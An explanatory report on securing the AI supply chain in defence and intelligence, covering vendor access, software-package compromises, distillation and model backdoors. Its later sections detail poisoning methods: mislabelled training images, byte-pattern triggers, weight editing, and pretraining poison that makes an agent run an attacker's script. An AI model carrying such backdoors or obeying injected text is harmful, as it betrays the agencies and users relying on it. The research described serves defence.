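# Securing the AI supply chain in defence and intelligence

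## What the AI supply chain is and how models reach defence and intelligence users

The AI supply chain is the data, models, software, hardware, hosting and services used to build and run an AI system. In defence and intelligence, private companies supply much of it. An officer who asks a chatbot to draft a logistics plan is using a model that one company trained, on chips that another designed, in a data centre that may belong to a third. Securing this chain means preventing hostile states from tampering with any part of it, and keeping the system running when a supplier fails, changes its product or gets into a dispute with its customer. Governments have long vetted the makers of ships, radios and ordinary software, but AI models are harder to inspect than any of these products, and agencies have adopted the most capable models within about two years.

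### The six components

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Seven foreign agencies co-signed it, including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Training data is what a model learns patterns from, such as an enormous body of text for a chatbot or images labelled by people for a system that spots vehicles in drone video. The model uses those patterns to turn an input, such as a question or a picture, into an output. Software includes the frameworks developers use to train the model, the libraries that load and run it, and the program on the user's screen. Infrastructure is the data centres, networks and cloud platforms that the software runs on. Hardware is the chips, mainly graphics processors and other accelerators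 that do AI's arithmetic quickly, along with their drivers and firmware (the low-level code that operates a device). Third-party services are anything an outside company does for the agency, from storing its data to developing and managing the entire system.

The components overlap, since a third-party service can contain the other five. An agency that buys a finished chatbot also gets training data and chips that others chose, usually without seeing either. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Melina Beykou writes that buyers of AI products have little or no view of the underlying datasets and weights, or of the services that host and update the models. For infrastructure and hardware, the Australian agency and its partners mostly recommend the same precautions as for any other computing equipment; the less familiar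 problems are in the data and the models.

### Weights, training and access

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A large language model has billions of them. In the first stage of training a language model, the developer's computers feed it a passage of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, fact and habit that no engineer wrote in by hand. The weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model.

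Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a task by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. An intelligence service might fine-tune a model on the service's past reports so that it follows their formats and vocabulary. The adapted model keeps most of what the original learned, which can include information or behaviour the service does not want.

How an agency reaches a model decides who controls it.

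| Mode of access | Who holds the weights | Who can see the queries | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a network, on the developer's servers | The developer | The developer, unless the contract and the system's design prevent it | The developer, at any time |
| Installed on government-controlled machines | The developer keeps the original; a copy sits in the government's environment | The agency, and possibly the company that runs the machines for it | The agency or its contractor, by installing a replacement |
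| Open-weight model on the agency's own machines | Anyone who has downloaded it | The agency | The agency, by fine-tuning or replacing its copy |

The first arrangement is how most of the public uses a chatbot. It is the cheapest to set up but leaves the customer most exposed, because the developer can withdraw or replace the model overnight. An installed copy keeps working whatever the developer does. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, gives the agency the most independence, but there may be no contracted supplier responsible for it. There are also many models to choose from. Beykou's commentary for RUSI put the number of public models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, at over 2.5 million in February 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to prefer reputable providers and to treat everything from the web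 as untrusted.

### From developer to user

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, sued the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War) in 2026. The undisputed facts in the case's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) give an unusually full public account of how a commercial model gets into national security work. Much of that account rests on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut.

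The developer trains the model and keeps the original weights. The model often reaches the agency through an intermediary. As FedScoop reported, AI companies have partnered with cloud providers that already hold approval under FedRAMP, the US government's common approval scheme for cloud services, so that they don't have to start the process from scratch. Anthropic did this in November 2024, when, according to Open's *THE CLAUDE WAR*, it joined with Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis company Palantir to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through such partners' platforms. Anthropic restricts these models to people who work in classified environments. The intermediary may be the prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government and brings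 in other suppliers. In that case the agency may have no direct agreement with the developer for that system.

Security approval covers the vendor, the systems its models run on, and the models themselves. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic as a company before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work. Classified systems need separate accreditation. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate its behaviour. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

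Once a model is in service, its developer has little access to it or control over it. Anthropic hands the model to the department or to a prime contractor, and after that, the court found, it cannot see what users type, alter the model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The cloud provider and the prime contractor, by contrast, may operate the machines and software that queries pass through, so what their staff can read depends on the contract and on how the agency has set up the system.

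In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from the claim that the company had any such access. That settles the question for Claude as the Pentagon then ran it, but not necessarily for Google's Gemini, which the Pentagon also uses. Google is both the developer and a cloud provider, so the separation between the two roles has to come from the contract and from how Google runs its government service.

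Cutting off the developer's access after delivery also does not remove anything that the developer, or someone who tampered with its data, put into the model beforehand. The agency receives the weights only after training is over, so it has to judge the finished model.

### How a model differs from ordinary software

An engineer with an ordinary program's source code can, with patience, work out what it will do in a given case and compare two versions line by line. The code that runs an AI model is often short, but the model's behaviour comes from its weights, and nobody can yet read a large model's weights and work out with any completeness how it will behave. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that government lawyers in the Anthropic case called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware.

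Their point about inspection was valid, but it applies to every supplier's models, as the government conceded. Evaluators can still test a model by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with people's answers and with baselines for the model. Good tests can show that a model summarises reports accurately or that it refuses too often. But they only sample its behaviour, because there are far too many possible inputs to cover. They can therefore easily miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.

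A developer who starts from someone else's model also takes on its blind spots, any tampering, and the effects of data the developer may never have seen. Ordinary software carries a similar risk because most programs include other people's libraries, but developers can usually find the faulty library and install a corrected release. When training has spread a flaw across billions of weights, there is no single part to replace, so the developer may have to fine-tune the model or train another, then check whether the flaw is gone.

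Each new version of a model needs its own tests for the same reason. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model to replace the old one completely, rather than patching the deployed model, so good results from the old model are weak evidence about its successor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore recommend that organisations keep a register of the specific versions they have tested and approved, and test each new version before using it. A deployed model that receives no further training stays as it was when tested, so Michael's worry that Claude would "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data did not apply to the way the Pentagon ran it. The worry does apply to systems that keep learning while in use or that their owners repeatedly fine-tune, and the Australian guidance recommends testing those periodically.

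Even two current models with the same brand name can behave differently. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the general commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, found that the model refused some of its prompts, though nobody had tampered with anything. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. An approval that listed only "Claude" would not have specified which of the two models it covered.

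### How much agencies already use

The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Gemini as its first model, for a workforce of more than three million service members, civilians and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, and that all three models were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Claude was due to join them until the dispute over its conditions of use. The Pentagon had announced that ChatGPT was coming about six months earlier, in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described months of security testing in between. Approval was slow by the standards of the industry, where developers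 can release a new model in that time.

Use has grown much faster than approval. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using any generative AI when the current administration took office. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported an official figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total. By either count, more than half the workforce has tried the platform. Many people use it for more than chat. In the first six months, the Department of War counted hundreds of thousands of agents, which are models with tools that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.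 These are mostly office uses so far, but Mazol said that the department would extend the most advanced commercial models to its secret and top secret networks.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is used closer to the fighting. It combines satellite imagery, drone video, intelligence, troop records and logistics data, and commanders use it to find and choose targets, among other things. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a report from the same conference. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said there that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That figure indicates how fast US forces were striking and how much they relied on Maven, but not how many of the targets were the right ones.

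Maven also shows how users of a single interface can depend on several suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that the Marine Corps describes it as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform that holds the department's own data. The Pentagon has raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Other companies' models run inside the platform. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that a government version of Grok had been used there during the Iran operations. In March, the Pentagon had ordered Claude removed from all its systems, including Maven. Going back to older tools would be difficult. In Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of the systems the military previously used to analyse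 data.

British agencies have published much less about what they run. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), by two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, bases its proposals partly on Bailo, a process that the signals intelligence agency GCHQ uses to manage machine-learning models over their working lives. Bailo is evidence that GCHQ has enough models to need a common way of tracking them, but it does not indicate how many come from outside suppliers.

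### Why agencies buy instead of build

Powell and Oswald argue that British national security bodies need industry to keep pace because government is short of the necessary skills and money. They also warn that an agency that hands over a stage of design or development may lose direct oversight of it. American experience also suggests that defence bodies need industry. Before GenAI.mil, Pentagon staff relied on what Mazol called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Use grew after the department brought in commercial models, though a department-wide launch with strong backing from senior leaders must have helped as well.

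Computing power is a further obstacle, and a worse one for secret work than for industry. Harper reported that Mazol told the September conference that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that secure computing is very expensive. An agency that wanted to build its own large model would therefore need a secure data centre before it could train on classified data. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, which would pay for such data centres. Mazol described them as "sovereign", government-owned and contractor-operated.

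## How hostile states could compromise the supply chain

An agency that buys its AI also depends on its suppliers' suppliers, including the contractors who label data, the volunteers who maintain free software, and the people who wrote the web pages in the training set. A hostile state can compromise a defence system through any of them without touching the agency's own network. Its choice of target would depend on its aim.

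### Four aims

Security specialists usually sort the harm an attacker can do into loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. With AI, it helps to split integrity in two, because making a model generally worse requires different access from making it wrong in a chosen way. A hostile state therefore has four possible aims.

| Aim | Access the state needs | Components that give it |
|---|---|---|
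| Steal secrets or technology | For secrets, a view of what users type or of the files the system reads. For technology, a copy of the weights or a great many of the model's answers | Secrets: hosting, software, third-party services. Technology: the developer's computers, or an ordinary customer account |
| Degrade the system | A way to change training data or weights, without much precision | Training data, labels, model files |
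| Steer its outputs | The same, plus some knowledge of the agency's task, or control of text the model reads while in use | Training and fine-tuning data, weights, documents the system looks up |
| Deny its use | Control of something the system cannot run without | Chips, hosting, third-party services, software updates |

To steal secrets, an attacker must get data out of a network as well as gain access to it. Malicious code on a network with no internet connection can collect passwords but cannot send them out, so a spy may have more success at a developer's or contractor's office than inside a classified system. An attacker who wants to degrade or steer a model does not need to get data out, because the change is already in the model when it arrives.

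Degrading a model is easier than steering it, because steering requires the state to guess what the agency will ask and change those answers while leaving the rest alone. But degradation is also easier to catch, because an agency that tests a bad model will probably reject it. In joint guidance that New Zealand's NCSC also publishes, as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the Australian agency and its partners similarly distinguish between poisoning that worsens a model's overall performance, poisoning that biases it on particular subjects, and backdoors.

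A hostile state may not need secret access to cut off supply, because it can stop exports. In a commentary for RUSI, Beykou cites the car industry's trouble in late 2025 over export controls on Nexperia's chips from China. The restrictions came after the Dutch government moved to take control of the company's European operation.

### Training data and the people who label it

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Language models learn from text gathered across the web, so an attacker can attempt this without breaking into any system, by publishing a page, editing a publicly editable one, or contributing to a public dataset. But the attacker cannot be sure that a developer will collect the material or that the developer's filters will let it through.

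Datasets are harder to defend than software files because they are too large for anyone to read. The usual check is to compare a file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher gives, but New Zealand's NCSC and its partners point out that this detects only changes made after publication. It misses data that was poisoned at the source. Attackers can also target a model already in service by planting text in the web pages or documents it looks up to answer questions, which the model may then follow as instructions. This is called indirect prompt injection.

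The allied agencies say that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but they name no country, model or incident in their guidance. Researchers have shown under controlled conditions that poisoning works, but the public evidence that any state has done it is much weaker.

Labelling contractors offer a more direct route than seeding the web, with less guesswork, because they already work with the data that the developer intends to use. Developers pay these outside companies to mark objects in images, rank a chatbot's answers and write example solutions to expert problems. A contractor who deliberately marked some missile launchers as lorries would teach the model to overlook launchers.

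In 2026 intruders broke into Mercor, an American start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They seem to have come to copy data rather than alter it. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, reported on 2 April that the company had confirmed a breach. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened investigations, and that there was a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. The developers worried that the thieves had learned how they train their models. Nobody has publicly tied the breach to a state, but a foreign intelligence service would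 have wanted the same files.

### Models from public repositories

Anyone can upload a model to a site such as Hugging Face. An attacker can take a respected open-weight model, alter its weights by further training, and publish the result under a name that a hurried engineer might mistake for the original's. Any system built on that copy will then include the altered weights.

A model file can be dangerous even when the model's weights are sound. To share a model, a developer saves it to a file, a step called serialisation. Some common formats store instructions for rebuilding the model alongside the weights, and the loading program runs them all, including any an attacker has added. The attacker's code therefore runs when an analyst opens the file, before the analyst has used the model. Testing the model's answers won't reveal this, because the model may work perfectly. Attackers can also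 scatter pieces of malicious code among the weights, which antivirus software seldom scans, and reassemble them when the model loads.

Formats that store only weights and cannot execute anything are a good remedy for model files that run code. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners recommend these formats and see few drawbacks to them. The formats do not protect against poisoned weights, which are stored as numbers like any others. The agencies also cite research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular sharing sites and the sites' security checks did not flag them. They do not connect those files to any state.

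Developers seem to be aware of security problems in the AI supply chain. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and used a trained classifier to identify 312,868 about security. They then read a sample of 753. Unsafe file loading was among the most frequent complaints, and problems with models and data often had no concrete fix. The study measures what developers discuss rather than how often they are attacked, and the researchers checked the classifier on only 100 posts. Still, it is some evidence that developers know least about how to fix the parts of the supply chain that are specific to AI.

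### Software packages

Most of the well-documented compromises involve ordinary software. Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Installing one package often installs others, so a malicious release can reach machines whose owners have never heard of the package. In AI work, the program that loads the package may also have credentials for models, datasets and cloud accounts.

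The intruders got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to many companies' AI services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool for scanning code for security flaws. The attackers exploited Trivy to obtain a token that let them publish releases of LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026 they released versions that collected passwords and keys from each machine and sent them to a remote server. Attackers can use credentials stolen this way to poison other packages.

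The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably smaller, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and it is unclear from the count whether any defence contractor was among them. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations took the newest version. According to the security company Integrity360, researchers found the malicious code after a mistake in it made it multiply until it crashed their system. Nolan linked the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which has reportedly talked of partnering with extortion gangs. That suggests the attackers were criminals looking for money, and there is no known link to a state.

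LiteLLM's maintainers then followed PyPI's recommendation to replace long-lived publishing tokens with ones that soon expire. In October attackers got in again because nobody had revoked a LiteLLM master key, which let them steal GitHub login tokens, as The Hacker News reported in *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reported that they used those tokens to submit and approve malicious releases. Short-lived publishing tokens give little protection once an attacker controls the account that starts a release.

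In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, Microsoft's Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) describe code in the October version that hooked into Python's startup, stole credentials and loaded more code from elsewhere. Such a hook runs whenever Python starts on the machine, even if nobody is using LiteLLM. No state has a known connection to this attack either.

Some malicious packages spread on their own. Shai-Hulud, a worm that went through npm in 2025, steals the credentials of programmers who install it and can use them to publish infected versions of other packages. According to Beykou's commentary for RUSI, it affected up to 25,000 projects. The Hacker News reported in *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) that the worm appeared in version 0.5.144 of the tensorlake package in October 2026. Neither outbreak has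 a known link to a state.

On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, someone hijacked the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package for sending web requests that typically has more than 100 million downloads a week. For about three hours, new releases contained a hidden program that gave the attackers remote access to Windows, Mac and Linux machines. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google attribute the attack to a financially motivated group connected with North Korea. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also blames a North Korean group, and links it to the compromises of three other npm packages: debug, chalk and typo-crypto. The four attacks ran from March 2025 to March 2026, and Amazon has only medium confidence in the attribution, according to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea's Sapphire Sleet*.

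OpenAI was among those who installed the poisoned axios package. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes how the package got into an automated process that signs the company's Mac applications, where it had access to the signing materials. Macs use that signature to check that an application comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the certificate could have passed off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificate, although, according to The Hacker News (2026), it said it had found no evidence of access to user data, compromise of its systems or changes to its software.

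Code from a state-linked group had therefore run inside the release process of a company that supplies the Pentagon. This is serious, but Axios is a general web tool, the group usually steals money, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it was targeting OpenAI in particular. A state seeking intelligence could use the same method more patiently. Russia's foreign intelligence service did so in 2020, when it hid code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software many governments ran.

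Waiting before installing new releases is a simple defence against attacks that are discovered quickly. PyPI suggests setting installation tools to ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three days, and recording the exact fingerprint of every package so that nothing changes unnoticed. A three-day wait would have kept out both the March version of LiteLLM and the poisoned axios. It also delays security fixes unless someone exempts them, and it would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, where the malicious code went undetected for months.

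### The developer's own staff

An employee may already have access that an outsider would have to steal. Depending on the job, that person could copy weights, alter fine-tuning data or change the version that goes to customers, which could serve any of the four aims. A state could recruit or pressure an employee, or take over their account, as the attackers did with the axios maintainer. Fingerprints and signatures do not protect against this, because the altered model would come by the approved route with a genuine signature.

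Developers can guard against a compromised employee by requiring a second person to approve every change to a model or its data. This works only if the two people's accounts are separate, and that separation failed in October's attack on LiteLLM. Automated processes need the same limits as staff, because some can sign and release software without anyone checking. There is no publicly known case of a state using a developer's employee to tamper with a model, though a careful operation might well stay secret.

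### How much buyers can see

Organisations can guard these entry points only if they know which suppliers they depend on. Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre tried to find out how many do in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Plexal is a British company that runs innovation programmes with government. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a British public-private partnership, supported the research. The researchers surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, held a workshop for 17 people in September 2025, and reviewed the literature. Participants included people from government, Microsoft, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group.

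In the survey, 14 of the 18 respondents (78 per cent) reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, and five (28 per cent) reported that their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance. The sample is far too small to represent British industry, let alone defence. However, most respondents work in technology and security, and less specialised buyers probably have even less visibility.

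The study usefully lists 11 "grey zones", where responsibility is unclear or split between organisations. They include labelling services, open-source packages, and the automated tools that assemble software from public registries. In 2026, after the study's workshop, attackers got in through all three: a labelling supplier at Mercor, an open-source package in LiteLLM, and an automated build process at OpenAI. Another grey zone, especially relevant to defence, is joint work in which public bodies and companies share data and models without jointly managing the risk.

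Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre also work through three hypothetical cases: a backdoor planted in training data, a poisoned model on a public site, and a malicious connector that copies or changes data passing between an AI system and an outside service. These cases help an organisation plan its defences but do not show how often such attacks happen.

### Distillation

There is far more public evidence about Chinese companies copying the abilities of American models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model's outputs include its reasoning, the developer can collect that too. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones.

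In April 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, according to the news site Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency, named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that since late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and sent requests through grey-market proxies called "transfer stations" that hide a customer's location.

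The agencies judge that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, but they do not say that it gave orders. They are more confident in calling distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's disclosures, which named seven Chinese laboratories, measure how much the practice contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

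Some details in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek's collection took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its sources, which came out in August and September 2025. The sources listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI open-weight model that anyone can download, so Moonshot didn't need to evade any controls to use it. These problems don't refute the main allegation, but they are a reason to want the underlying evidence.

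China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and that the allegations are groundless and have no legal basis. Chen and Li (2026) reported the reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry has a point about the technique, since distillation is not itself illegal and the American agencies call it legitimate and useful. The agencies object that the companies got access by breaking the developers' terms of use and evading their regional restrictions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, goes further and refers to fraudulent accounts. It also found that American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese models, so some of the transfer is ordinary trade.

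Distillation is a loss of technology rather than a form of tampering. The company doing it sees only the model's answers and does not obtain the weights or the ability to change them, so an officer using Claude or ChatGPT gets the same model as before. It harms the United States by giving a rival, and perhaps the rival's armed forces, a capable model sooner and for less money.

One proposed remedy could affect honest customers, however. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers who suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers to make the copied data less useful. They suggest watching for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. A defence contractor testing a model with thousands of prompts might look much the same, and if the developer mistook this for distillation, the contractor would be evaluating answers that had been deliberately made worse. An agency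 with an installed copy that the developer cannot access would not have this problem.

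## Hidden behaviour planted in models, and how well it can be found

Unlike distillation, a backdoor changes the model the agency uses, and the change has no visible effect until the model receives an input chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. An attacker could plant a backdoor through most of the entry points described above, from labelling contractors to public model sites. It is less clear whether a buyer could find it afterwards.

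### How a backdoor works

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on 100,000 labelled pictures to sort vehicles in drone video into missile launchers, lorries and cars. An attacker at the labelling company adds 500 pictures of launchers with a small red triangle on the roof and labels them all as lorries. The model learns what a launcher looks like from thousands of correctly labelled pictures, so the easiest way for it to match the attacker's 500 labels is to treat the triangle as a sign of a lorry. The finished model recognises ordinary launchers but labels any launcher with a triangle as a lorry, so an army that knew this could disguise its launchers by painting triangles on them.

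The usual accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. Testers keep back some labelled pictures, show them to the finished model and count the correct answers. If none of those pictures contains a red triangle, the backdoored model scores as well as a clean one. Testers would soon catch the backdoor if they thought to try a red triangle, but the trigger could be any shape, colour, word or pattern of bytes.

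Attackers can also make a trigger more selective. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, built thousands of backdoored models to test ways of detecting them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes image models in which the trigger worked on only one class of object. The builders had also added the trigger to pictures of other objects and left those labels correct. In the invented example, a triangle on a car would then do nothing. Other triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour, and some tinted the whole picture as a photo filter does. Such restrictions make it less likely that anyone will set off the backdoor by accident.

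An attacker can plant hidden behaviour in a model without mislabelling any training data. TrojAI's testers trained intrusion detectors, which sort network traffic into harmless and malicious, on the first 784 bytes of each session, laid out as a 28-by-28 greyscale image. They inserted a pattern of bytes into some of the harmless sessions and kept the label "harmless", so checking the labels would reveal no mistakes. The detectors learned to treat the pattern as a sign of harmless traffic, and an intruder could then add it to malicious traffic to get past them.

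An attacker who already has a model's weights can edit them directly instead of poisoning its training data. Reese and colleagues describe a technique called BadEdit, which used only 15 sample texts and their poisoned counterparts to plant backdoors in language models of up to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The backdoors' success rate was often close to 100%, and the models' ordinary performance barely changed. This method suits an attacker who wants to republish an altered copy of an open-weight model.

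### How few documents are enough

How easily an outsider can poison a large language model depends heavily on how much poisoned text the attack requires. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would require more.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller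 sizes. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after the first stage of training, before anyone had turned the model into an assistant. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

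With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but poisoning with 100 documents failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was no harder to poison, although it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. When they increased the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data. An agency that fine-tunes a model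 on its own reports therefore can't count on a large clean dataset to cancel out the effect of a few poisoned examples.

The 250-document result has several limits. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also put the documents directly into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the gibberish test involved no memory access or data theft, so it does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing behaviour in one of today's largest models.

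### From gibberish to commands

A year later, a team including two of the same researchers addressed both main gaps, survival and harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then put each model through three stages of clean training that turned it into an agent able to carry out requests by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. Since the attacker could rewrite that script at any time, one planted command would give them lasting control over what happened on the victim's machine.

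The team compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog or a manual page, and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The second kind worked far better. The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a learned way of replying but contains nothing that would correct a false claim about computers.

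They also compared a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, with a trigger that would occur naturally on the computers of a company called Anthropic, namely any file path containing the word "anthropic". The table covers the documents that stated the rule as a fact. It gives the share of prompts on which the agent, after all the clean training, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

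| Model size (parameters) | File path containing "anthropic" | String of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples on versions of the test tasks without the trigger. They also did as well as clean models on general benchmarks. The file-path trigger is the more worrying one for defence because the victim supplies it. A directory name that only one ministry uses could presumably work as a trigger too, and the attacker would need no access to the ministry's network to set it off.

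The 92.7 per cent figure counts a success if any of 32 attempts works, which is reasonable for an agent in constant use but overstates the chance on a single request. It also required roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the 250-document experiment. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, Hu and colleagues found that the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. The download would fail on a classified network with no internet connection, but a command to delete files would not need one.

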